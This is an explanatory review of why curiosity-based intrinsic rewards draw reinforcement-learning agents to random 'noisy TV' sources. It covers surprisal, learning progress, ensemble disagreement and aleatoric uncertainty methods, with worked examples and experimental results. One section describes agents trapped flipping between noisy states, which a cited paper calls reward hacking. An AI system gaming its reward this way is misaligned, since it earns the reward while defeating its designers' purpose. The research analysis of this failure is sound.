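# Why curiosity rewards fail in random environments, and what is still unexplained

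## How a curious agent is rewarded, and how noise captures it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number, its reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Usually the reward comes from the task, such as a game score, and researchers call it extrinsic. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience. A common kind rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict, and researchers add it to make agents explore.

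An agent rewarded for failed predictions can get stuck watching something it cannot predict, because the reward continues for as long as the unpredictability lasts. The standard example is a television showing static, so this is called the noisy TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to the beginning of the field. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the problem with random environments soon emerged. That same year he proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time, an idea now called learning progress. Many other remedies have followed, and researchers still disagree about exactly what goes wrong.

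### Sparse rewards and the bonus for surprise

The agent is trained to increase its expected discounted sum of rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

This kind of learning needs some reward to start from. If every sequence of actions the agent tries earns zero, the agent has no basis for improving its policy. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) calls rewards sparse when they are zero at most time steps. A standard test for sparse rewards is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, keys and traps. As *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes, the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and an agent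 that presses buttons at random may never see one.

The usual answer is to pay the agent for exploring while it has nothing else to go on:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to the task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used 0.01, without tuning, in one set of Atari runs. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus is solving a different problem from the one its designers care about. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) notes that a bonus that never fades may pull the trained policy away from the best solution of the task. Designers can shrink β during training, but this phases out exploration on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has learned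 anything.

To compute a bonus for surprise, the agent needs a world model (nowadays a neural network) that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The bonus is the surprisal of the actual next observation, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the world model assigned to it. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with probability one has a surprisal of zero. Many systems use squared prediction error, which is a special case. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around a single guess, the surprisal is the squared distance between guess and outcome, up to a constant and a scale factor.

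The reward works well in many environments. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on it alone, with no game score and no signal that an episode had ended. The agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on how the world model represented the screen, and they discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games so that players who seek out new things also tend to make progress.

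### What surprisal pays for

Two kinds of uncertainty can make an observation hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more experience removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and it remains however much data the agent collects. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) gives the example of a die, whose rolls keep a high surprisal no matter how many the model has seen. For a fair six-sided die, the surprisal is about 2.6 bits per roll.

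Surprisal is a sum of the two, and the derivation takes a few lines. Let θ stand for a complete description of how the environment behaves. The agent does not know θ but has beliefs about it, p(θ), based on everything it has seen so far. Each candidate θ gives the next observation s a probability p(s | θ), and the agent's forecast p(s) is the average of these, weighted by its beliefs. Now add and subtract log p(s | θ) in the expression for surprisal:

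−log p(s) = log [ p(s | θ) / p(s) ] − log p(s | θ)

Then average both sides over the environments the agent considers possible and over the observations each would produce. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(s | θ) / p(s) equals p(θ | s) / p(θ), the belief in θ after the observation divided by the belief before. The average of its logarithm measures how far the observation is expected to move the agent's beliefs, which is the expected information gain. The other term averages to the entropy that s would still have for an observer who already knew θ. So:

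expected surprisal = expected information gain + entropy that remains once the environment is known

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the identity in this form and identify the last term with the noisy TV. Caron and colleagues reach the same identity by starting from expected information gain, which they write as the entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy given the parameters.

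Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. It forecasts heads on the next flip with probability 3/4, so the expected surprisal is 0.81 bits. If the agent knew which coin it had, the expected surprisal would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. The remaining 0.31 bits are information gain. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows the coin is fair, so the information gain drops to zero, while the expected surprisal rises from its initial 0.81 bits to 1 bit per flip.

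In a deterministic environment the leftover entropy is zero, so expected surprisal equals expected information gain. This largely explains why prediction error did so well on games. Noise doesn't affect the agent's choices if it is the same everywhere, because it adds the same amount to the expected reward for every option. It can distort those choices only when some places or actions are noisier than others. Caron and colleagues illustrate this with a curve-fitting problem. Under uniform noise, the entropy of the forecast and the expected information gain were highest in roughly the same regions. When they made one well-sampled region noisier than the rest, the entropy peaked there, while the expected information gain stayed low.

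Caron and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the model, a reward for information gain falls to zero as data accumulate. They point out that prediction error is not guaranteed to do so.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the consequences in settings where an agent gathers data about something hidden. One was the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent submits guesses and is told how many pegs are correct. With accurate feedback, a policy trained on surprisal did about as well as one trained directly on the task. The researchers then corrupted one colour in each game, so that any guessed peg of that colour changed to a random colour before scoring. The policy trained on surprisal now did worse than random guessing. In another test, the agent had to estimate an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than others, in a checkerboard pattern. As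 training went on, the policy earned more surprisal, but the data it gathered became steadily less useful for predicting the function. The forecasts came either from an exact Bayesian calculation or from a network that approximated it closely, so bad prediction is not to blame here. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same outcome for a world model that learns as it goes, describing a "complete failure" of raw prediction error in an environment with noisy cells.

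### A television against a corridor

The identity gives the reward for a single step, but noise gains most of its advantage because an agent plans over many. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is at a junction. On one side is a television whose screen turns black or white at random at every step, and the agent already knows that the odds are even. On the other side is a corridor of 20 cells it has never visited. Each cell gives a reward of 1 bit on the first visit, all of it information, and nothing afterwards.

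Watching the television gives a reward of 1 bit at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 bits. The corridor gives 1 bit per step for only 20 steps, for a total of (1 − 0.99^20) / (1 − 0.99), or about 18 bits. The agent could also explore first and watch later, but it would have to walk back through 20 cells that no longer give any reward.

| Plan | Value under surprisal | Value under information gain |
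|---|---|---|
| Watch the television from the start | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Explore the corridor and stay at its end | 18.2 bits | 18.2 bits |
| Explore, walk back, then watch | 85.1 bits | 18.2 bits |

The television doesn't need to be very noisy to win. It gives the same reward per step as a new cell, but its reward never runs out. Exploring and staying away from the television would be the better plan only if each new cell gave about 5.5 bits. A shorter horizon narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At γ = 0.9, the television is worth 10 bits and the corridor 8.8. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett prove that, in their own example, surprisal favours a display of known randomness over an informative action at every discount factor below one.

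When the agent also receives a task reward, the curiosity weight β determines whether noise still captures it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives a small example with eight states in a row and a task reward at the far end. In two states near the start, a "watch TV" action sends the agent at random to one of those two states. With γ = 0.95 and β of 4 or more, a simple learning agent reliably ended up flipping between them and did not collect the task reward. *BAMDP Shaping* calls this reward hacking, which means behaviour that earns the reward as written but defeats its purpose.

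### Noise in a place and noise on demand

The agent in the corridor example must go to the television to watch it, but other sources of noise are available wherever the agent is. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, separate the two cases. State noise is present in a place regardless of what the agent does, like a television that is already on. Action-triggered noise is randomness the agent can switch on itself, as with a remote control. They built both into a simulated three-room maze. For state noise, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. For action-triggered noise, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph from a large collection.

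An agent that has explored the corridor must spend steps walking back to a fixed television, and one that keeps moving may pass a noisy wall only occasionally. An agent with a remote control can change the picture from wherever it is. At every step it can compare the reward for a new picture with the reward for a new place, and it eventually runs out of new places.

Savinov and colleagues describe the remote control as a thought experiment. An agent searching a maze for a valuable goal also holds a device that puts a random image on a screen at each press, and a reward for surprise draws it to the screen. They call this "couch-potato" behaviour. They also saw something similar in simulated 3D mazes where no such device had been added. Firing a weapon was one of the ordinary actions, and an agent trained with a standard prediction-error bonus learned to keep firing, which produced interesting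 images for it to look at. The effects of the shots need not have been strictly random, since a view that is merely hard to predict would also earn the bonus.

### The 2018 maze experiment

In the experiment that most later work cites, Burda and colleagues gave the agent a remote control. They had not seen noise capture their agents in the games of the large-scale study, so they built an environment to make it happen. They started from a maze of nine rooms made with Unity, a game engine. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, look 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. The only extrinsic reward was +1 for reaching the goal.

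When the maze had no television, agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. They ran the test with two types of features, which are compressed descriptions of the screen that the world model predicts instead of raw pixels. Random features come from a neural network whose weights are set randomly and never change. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations, so they should keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. With the television present, learning slowed "drastically", though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

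The study presents these results as learning curves, by default averages of three runs, and gives no figures for the size of the delay or the share of runs that recovered. It shows a long delay and, in some runs, an escape, which is a weaker effect than the permanent capture in the thought experiment. The results are still consistent with the arithmetic, because these agents also earned extrinsic reward, and an agent that has reached the goal a few times by chance may have reason to prefer it to the screen. The maze also tested only noise triggered by the agent's actions. Because the agent can change the channel, inverse-dynamics features would not be expected to filter it out, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* takes the experiment as proof that this type of feature is vulnerable to noise that depends on actions.

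Burda and colleagues concluded more broadly that if an agent is itself the source of randomness in its environment, it can reward itself without making any progress. They added that true randomness is not necessary, since a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for the environment, or only a partial view of the environment can cause the same kind of lasting error.

### Four sources of prediction error

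The same group set this out more systematically in the random network distillation paper, which lists four reasons why a prediction error may be high:

1. **Too little data.** The predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. **Randomness.** The thing to be predicted is itself random.
3. **A model that cannot fit.** Necessary information is missing, or the model class is too limited for the target.
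4. **Failed optimisation.** A good predictor exists within the model class, but training does not find it.

Of the four sources of prediction error, only the lack of data makes the error a useful guide to exploration, but an agent sees a single number that combines all four. The identity derived above covers the first two sources, because it assumes a predictor that draws the correct conclusions from its data. For any other world model, a looser relation holds, in which expected surprisal equals the entropy of the environment's real response plus the distance between the model's forecast and the real probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The entropy term captures the randomness, and the other three sources all increase the distance. More exploration is sure to reduce only the part of the distance that comes from missing data.

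Rival explanations of the noisy TV blame different parts of the agent. One blames the reward, which responds to all four sources of prediction error when it should respond only to lack of data. The proposed fix is to reward learning progress or information gain instead. Another explanation is that the agent cannot tell lack of data from randomness soon enough to act on the difference. Hou and colleagues argue that most methods need strong prior assumptions or massive amounts of data before they filter out noise reliably, so noise dominates early exploration. A third explanation blames the features. If what the world model has to predict leaves out the static, randomness cannot affect the reward. Random network distillation takes this approach by setting a prediction problem whose answer is never random. The last explanation blames the training of the policy, which controls the agent's behaviour,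 whereas all four sources of error concern the predictor. A separate algorithm trains the policy on a reward that keeps changing as the predictor learns. Burda and colleagues warned in the large-scale study that changing rewards make learning difficult, and an agent could end up at the television because its policy training broke down.

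## The view that the reward pays for the wrong thing

One explanation of the noisy TV problem is that an agent stuck at a television is maximising its reward correctly, but its designers chose the wrong reward. They wanted a better world model, and the agent collects the reward whether or not it learns anything. Researchers who hold this view want to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead.

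The best evidence against the reward comes from experiments by Elmoznino and colleagues, in which rewarding surprisal led agents to useless data even when their forecasts were exact.

### Why improvement runs out

Take a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random, with even odds. If the world model predicts a shade of grey g, its average squared error is

(g − ½)² + ¼

The best prediction is mid-grey, which still leaves an error of ¼. An agent rewarded for squared error therefore gets at least ¼ per step on average for as long as it watches. Suppose instead that the reward is the fall in average error from one step to the next. If the successive errors are e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, the rewards add up to

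(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₀ − eₙ

The terms in the middle cancel. A model that starts by predicting black has an error of ½ and can bring it down to ¼, so the pixel can give at most ¼ in total reward, however long the agent watches.

The cancellation requires that the errors be averages over every value the pixel might take, and that the agent lose reward when its average error rises. Several published versions of the idea drop one of these conditions.

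### Schmidhuber's second network

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) wanted to avoid wasting training time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well or is unlikely to learn to predict better.

His system adds a second network, the confidence module, which learns to predict how large the world model's error will be in each situation. Both networks learn after every step, and the reward is the error the confidence module predicted before the update minus the error it predicts afterwards.

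If the confidence module is a simple lookup table that moves a fraction η of the way towards each new error, the reward works out as

reward = η × (predicted error − actual error)

When the agent watches a television, the predicted error settles at the average error. Errors above and below the average then cancel over time, so the agent gains nothing by staying. Where the world model is still learning, the reward is positive because the actual error stays below the predicted error, which is based on older, worse performance.

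Schmidhuber tried this in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted to the agent, partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. He compared the method only with random search, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement and how much from having any curiosity reward at all. In a later history of his work, Schmidhuber presents the 1991 reward for improvement as a more general form of his 1990 reward for errors.

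### Comparing like with like

An agent that compared its latest errors with its earlier ones, regardless of the situations that produced them, would record progress every time it turned from a television to a blank wall, because the wall is easier to predict. To avoid this, it has to compare errors from similar situations.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, presented a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. As *Category-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes it, the robot stores all its experiences and groups similar ones into regions. The researchers tried the method on a Sony AIBO robot dog, placed on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, swat or look at. The robot dealt with simpler aspects of its surroundings before more complex ones. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, in *The Playground Experiment*, attribute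 this to a preference for situations neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, applied the same principle to a robot surrounded by objects, some of which communicated, to support the idea that children discover communication through exploration and play.

A reward for learning progress should produce a sequence from simple to complex, but that sequence does not show how the robot would behave next to a source of endless noise.

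Researchers have never agreed on one formula for learning progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, describes learning progress as an easily computed approximation to the ideal way of choosing what to study, optimal only under specific assumptions. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should also explore when its errors rise, because the task may have changed or the agent may be forgetting what it knew. If rising errors count as negative progress, the agent will avoid what it needs to relearn. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5 to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task.

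Their remedy is to reward the absolute size of the change. This helps with forgetting, but it removes the second condition for the cancellation. An agent at a television estimates its average error from a limited number of observations, so the estimate drifts up and down by chance. With absolute values, drift in either direction earns a reward. Averaging over more observations reduces these false rewards only slowly, because halving a typical drift takes four times as many observations.

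### Do people follow learning progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on people. The study analysed data from 382 participants who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each trial, the participant saw a monster and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three of the families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants played 250 more and chose the family each time. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other group could play freely.

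Trying to learn made people more vulnerable to something like a noisy TV. The group preparing for the test spent 36.92 per cent of its trials on the random family, more than on any other. Participants who played freely spent 23.43 per cent there, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

To find out what drove these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which a family's appeal depended on two quantities, each with a weight that could differ from person to person. The first was the percentage of correct guesses over the last 15 trials with that family. A negative weight on it means the person sought out errors, much like an agent rewarded for prediction error. The second quantity was learning progress, the change in that percentage between the earlier and later parts of those 15 trials. The model with both quantities fitted best for more than 70 per cent of participants in each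 group.

In one subgroup, people's choices depended mainly on a preference for families where they made many mistakes, and in another, on a preference for families where they were improving. The people who followed progress spent less time on the random family, and 64.29 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, against 34.98 per cent of those who followed mistakes. The researchers formed the subgroups afterwards, from the fitted weights, so the difference in mastery may arise because quick learners had more progress to follow.

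People in general did not seek progress strongly either. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6 in both. Many participants must therefore have had negative weights, and so tended to leave families where they were improving. Progress is also hard to measure over 15 guesses. If a person compares seven of them with the other eight, luck alone typically makes the two scores on the random family differ by about 26 percentage points.

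Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a clearer preference for progress in a task where all the sequences were noisy but learnable. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. The two studies make a good case that people track their progress, but they don't show that doing so reliably protects people from noise.

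### Learning Progress Monitoring

The most developed modern version is Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and which they say the human findings inspired. It uses a world model and an error model, which predicts how large the world model's error was before its last update. The agent works as follows:

1. It takes an action, compares the next observation with the world model's prediction, and computes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
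2. It stores the transition in one memory and the size of the error in another, which holds only recent entries.
3. Its intrinsic reward is the error model's prediction minus the actual log error. Until the memory of errors is full, the reward is zero.
4. At regular intervals both networks learn from the stored data. The error model learns from errors that the previous version of the world model made, so its output serves as a record of past performance.

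Suppose the world model's mean squared error in a new corridor falls from 0.20 to 0.10 after an update. The reward is log 0.20 − log 0.10, or about 0.69. Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small. At a television, the update leaves the error about the same, so the reward averages about zero.

Apart from the logarithm and the batched updates, this reward is the same difference between predicted and actual error that the 1991 system gives with a lookup table. It also has the same drawback in new territory. The error model has no data from there, and if the place is harder to predict than expected, the first reward is negative. The agent benefits only when later updates reduce the error.

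Hou and colleagues first tracked rewards on images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring gave similar rewards for both kinds of transition from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which subtracts an estimate of the randomness from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave different rewards for the two kinds of transition until then. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that are far from those stored from the same episode, and it gave higher rewards for the random images throughout. A reward that was always zero would pass this test immediately, so the result means little unless the reward also makes agents explore.

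The three-room maze described earlier tests exactly that, because the agents there had no task reward. It has 2,176 positions an agent can visit, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs:

| Version of the maze | Best method | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | EDT | 1,276.1 |
| Noisy wall (state noise) | Learning Progress Monitoring | 1,434.0 |
| Random photographs when idle (action-triggered noise) | Learning Progress Monitoring | 1,340.0 |

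Hou and colleagues write that their method had the highest coverage in all three versions of the maze, but their plot shows EDT slightly ahead in the version without noise. They report that their method covered an average of 1,347.6 positions, which implies about 1,269 in the noise-free version if all three versions count equally. Several other methods also beat theirs in a noise-free driving task. These results don't count against the view that the reward is to blame, since a reward for improvement has no special advantage where there is no noise.

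More oddly, the method covered about 165 more positions with a noisy wall than without one. Random variation between runs may explain this, or the noise may have helped the agent spread out. Either way, the difference is larger than the method's average lead of 95.3 positions over its closest rival, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to Atari games. In the noisy version, these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, but its score rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. Another exploration bonus, EME, did best in Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation needed 50 million steps to begin scoring,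 while Learning Progress Monitoring began within 20 million. Its intrinsic reward faded as the agent exhausted familiar rooms and rose sharply when the agent reached a new region, so the initial penalty for unfamiliar places did not prevent exploration there.

### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues also claim that their reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain. This would usually mean that an action that yields more information also earns more reward, but their theorem proves something weaker.

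It concerns a set of candidate models. The agent has prior beliefs about which is right and updates them when it sees new data D. The reward r is the average log error of the candidates, weighted by the prior beliefs, minus the log error of the model that fits the data best. The theorem assumes that log p(D | θ), the log-likelihood of the data under model θ, equals −c times the model's log error plus a constant, with c positive. It concludes that

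r ≥ information gain / c

and that, under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

Writing the reward out in full shows what the inequality leaves open:

c × r = information gain + KL(prior ‖ posterior) + fit gap

The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old beliefs from the new ones, in the opposite direction from information gain. The fit gap is how much the best model's log-likelihood exceeds the average log-likelihood under the new beliefs. Neither term can be negative, which proves the inequality, but both can be large when the information gain is small.

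Suppose an agent has four candidate models and considers them equally likely. One action produces data that fit three of the models equally well and the fourth about a trillion times worse. This rules out one of the four models, an information gain of 0.42 bits. Another action produces data that fit one model 32 times better than each of the other three, an information gain of 1.44 bits. Yet c × r is 10 for the first action and 3.75 for the second, so the reward favours the action that gives the agent less information.

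The theorem therefore guarantees a minimum reward for informative actions, but it sets no upper limit on the reward for actions that yield very little information. Excessive reward for those actions causes the noisy TV problem.

A bigger difficulty is that the analysis assumes noise follows a bell curve of the same width for every observation. Such uniform noise doesn't distort an agent's choices even under surprisal, so the theorem covers a case in which the noisy TV problem does not arise. If noise varies from place to place, an error of a given size is strong evidence against a model when it occurs in a quiet corridor, but almost no evidence when it occurs at a television. A single average over all the errors counts both equally. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily extend the analysis beyond uniform noise, and they rely on the experiments instead.

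The theorem also describes a different calculation from the one the agent performs. The theorem averages over candidate models, while the agent's error model averages over errors that one earlier model made in different situations. The theorem's reward is never negative, but the agent's reward at a television must sometimes be negative to average zero. The agent's error model also has an advantage that the theorem leaves out. It takes the current observation and action as inputs, so it can learn that errors are always large at the television and small in the corridor. This probably explains the agent's results better than the theorem does.

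### When measuring progress makes things worse

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Vin Bhaskara and Haicheng Wang start from a broader goal, the improvement of the world model on everything the agent has seen so far. Each update may change the error on every past transition, and adding up all those changes at every step would be far too slow. But if the changes for one transition are summed over all later updates, without discounting, the terms in the middle cancel as they did for the pixel. What remains is the error when the agent visited the transition minus the error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error that a fully trained model would still make:

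reward = current error − expected error after full training

Subtracting zero from the current prediction error gives the ordinary prediction-error reward, and subtracting the error after one more update gives one-step learning progress. The paper's method trains a small network, the critic, to estimate the final error from the errors the world model makes just after each update.

They tested these rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns in the left half never changed, while those in the right half were random on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The measure of success was the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

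| How the agent explored | Final error | Late steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Error minus a running average for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Random moves | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

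One-step learning progress did much better than prediction error, but random moves beat it in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang caution that random exploration works unusually well when the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. It would do far worse in a maze.

One-step progress fails because it measures improvement on the same outcome the model has just learned from. Let m be the model's prediction for a noisy cell and s the pattern that appears. If the update moves the prediction a fraction η of the way towards s, the error shrinks from ‖s − m‖ to (1 − η)‖s − m‖. The reward is the difference, η‖s − m‖, which is always positive and is the prediction error multiplied by η. The model has become better at predicting a pattern that will not come back, and the next random pattern pulls the prediction in another direction.

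In this grid the false reward would never fade. Once the model predicts mid-grey for every pixel, each pixel is off by one half whatever the pattern, so the error is √200 × ½, or about 7.07, on every visit. The calculation exaggerates the effect for a real network, as the gap between 2.939 and 7.114 shows. This is probably because cells share the network's weights and its training algorithm blends each update with earlier ones, so a prediction does not move straight towards the latest pattern.

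Bhaskara and Wang put more weight on how much the one-step measure varies, since a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell. This variation alone would average out over many visits, but they also replaced negative rewards with zero, so losses no longer cancel gains. If a reward is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, this raises its average from zero to about 0.4σ. Like the absolute values that Chartouny and colleagues recommend, it rewards the agent for chance fluctuations.

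The critic smooths out the variation in the baseline, but it learns from errors measured just after an update on the same outcome, so its estimates should also be slightly too low. This may partly explain why agents using the critic spent less time in the learnable half than agents given the true noise level. The grid is also an easy test for a critic, because the error on a noisy cell is almost the same on every visit. The critic came within 5 per cent of the right value by step 400. It would take longer to learn the right value for a television if the model's error varied from picture to picture.

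Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the final errors. The agent with a bonus for rarely visited cells spent more of its late steps there than the randomly moving agent did, yet its final error was more than twice as large. The running-average agent and the one-step agent spent almost the same share of late steps there, but their final errors were 1.912 and 2.939. The order of visits, or how evenly the agent spread them, must matter too.

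The rewards of the one-step agent, the two agents with learned baselines and the agent given the true noise level all approximate the error that further training could remove. These agents' final errors range from 1.736 to 2.939, and random exploration falls within that range. In this grid, whether rewarding improvement worked better than random exploration depended on how the agent estimated its improvement.

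## The view that the agent cannot tell ignorance from chance in time

Researchers may already know the right reward, which is epistemic uncertainty alone. On this view, the agent fails because it has to estimate that uncertainty from limited data. Until the estimate is good, a television showing random pictures looks much like a place where there is something to learn. The results from the *Curiosity-Critic* grid fit this explanation, since several agents pursued nearly the same goal with estimates of different quality.

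### Noise, bias and variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, describe the difficulty with a standard breakdown of squared error:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of outcomes around their true average. If the agent trained its model many times, each time on a different set of experiences it might have had, the predictions would vary. Variance is the spread of those predictions around their average, and bias is the gap between that average and the true average outcome.

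Of noise, bias and variance, only variance can be expected to disappear with more data. If the model predicts the random black-and-white pixel by averaging the n values it has seen, the noise is ¼, the bias is zero and the variance is 1/(4n). After ten viewings the expected squared error is 0.275, of which more data can remove only 0.025. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that a curious agent should look for high variance but observes only the total error.

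An agent can estimate the variance in two ways. It can train several models and measure how much their predictions differ, or it can estimate the noise and subtract it from the error.

### Several models that disagree

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train a group of world models, called an ensemble, on the transitions the agent collects. Each model predicts the next state, and the intrinsic reward is the variance across the predictions. In unfamiliar states, none of the models has had relevant training, so their predictions differ and the reward is high.

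In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) gave the same reward to an agent that trains its exploration policy on trajectories its world model generates. The models in their ensemble start from different weights and are trained on the data in different orders. The models' predictions should move closer together as data accumulate and become identical once the agent has explored the whole environment.

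Noise stops causing disagreement between the models because each one learns to predict the average outcome. At the black-and-white pixel, every model ends up predicting mid-grey, so their predictions agree even though each model keeps making large errors. If each model has learned from its own n viewings, the expected variance across the ensemble is 1/(4n), which is the part of the error that more data can remove.

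Real ensembles consist of a few networks that share most of their data, so their disagreement also depends on how they were initialized and trained. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found signs of error in both directions. They compared exploration rewards in two small grid worlds, with 15 runs per method. One world was a maze with an exit and no randomness. In the other, the agent could catch butterflies that moved at random. At its best, the disagreement agent reached the exit in every episode, but it caught only 1.72 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for a random walker. The butterflies' movements may have distracted it, but it received no reward for catching them, so the low score could also mean it had little reason to go near them.

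Furutanpey and Dustdar also measured disagreement within their own agent, among networks that estimate future reward instead of the next state. It shrank to about 10⁻⁷, because networks that learn from shared targets tend to become alike. They concluded that this kind of disagreement underestimates information gain. This error is the opposite of the one that can hold an agent at a television, and it leaves the agent with no reason to explore. They relied on a bonus based on visit counts instead.

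### One model that predicts its own errors

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it, using a system they call an aleatoric mapping agent. Its world model is a neural network with two output heads. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts a variance, a measure of how far the outcome will typically fall from that prediction. The variance depends on the current observation and the action, so it can be high for pressing the button on a remote control and low for stepping forward.

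For a single pixel with error e and predicted variance v, training minimises

e² / v + λ log v

Predicting a high variance reduces the first term, and the second term is the price of doing so. The setting λ controls that price. If the squared error at some place has settled at an average of E, the best value of v is E/λ, so with λ = 1 the network learns the true size of its errors. The reward is then

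reward = e² − w × v

where w is the weight on the noise estimate. Suppose λ and w are both 1. In a new corridor, the second head might expect a squared error of 0.05, based on experience elsewhere, when the actual squared error is 0.5. The reward is 0.45. At a familiar television the squared error averages ¼, the head predicts ¼, and the reward averages zero.

The second head learns from the total error. If it adapts quickly enough, its predictions include the bias and even the variance that the world model has not yet removed. The agent is then rewarded only where its errors exceed what the second head predicts. Learning Progress Monitoring subtracts in the opposite order and rewards the later improvement. An aleatoric mapping agent is rewarded when it arrives somewhere new, and its reward may be negative while its predictions improve faster than the second head can adjust.

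Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of noise may be unreliable in territory unlike the training data, which is where exploration matters most.

### Which methods the televisions trapped

The 2022 conference version of this work, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, compares aleatoric mapping agents with methods that researchers had thought were robust to noise. One test used MiniGrid, a simple simulation of rooms and doors. An action that otherwise did nothing replaced about half of the agent's next view with random values. Random network distillation explored well without this noisy TV but poorly with it, while ensemble disagreement and the aleatoric mapping agent kept exploring.

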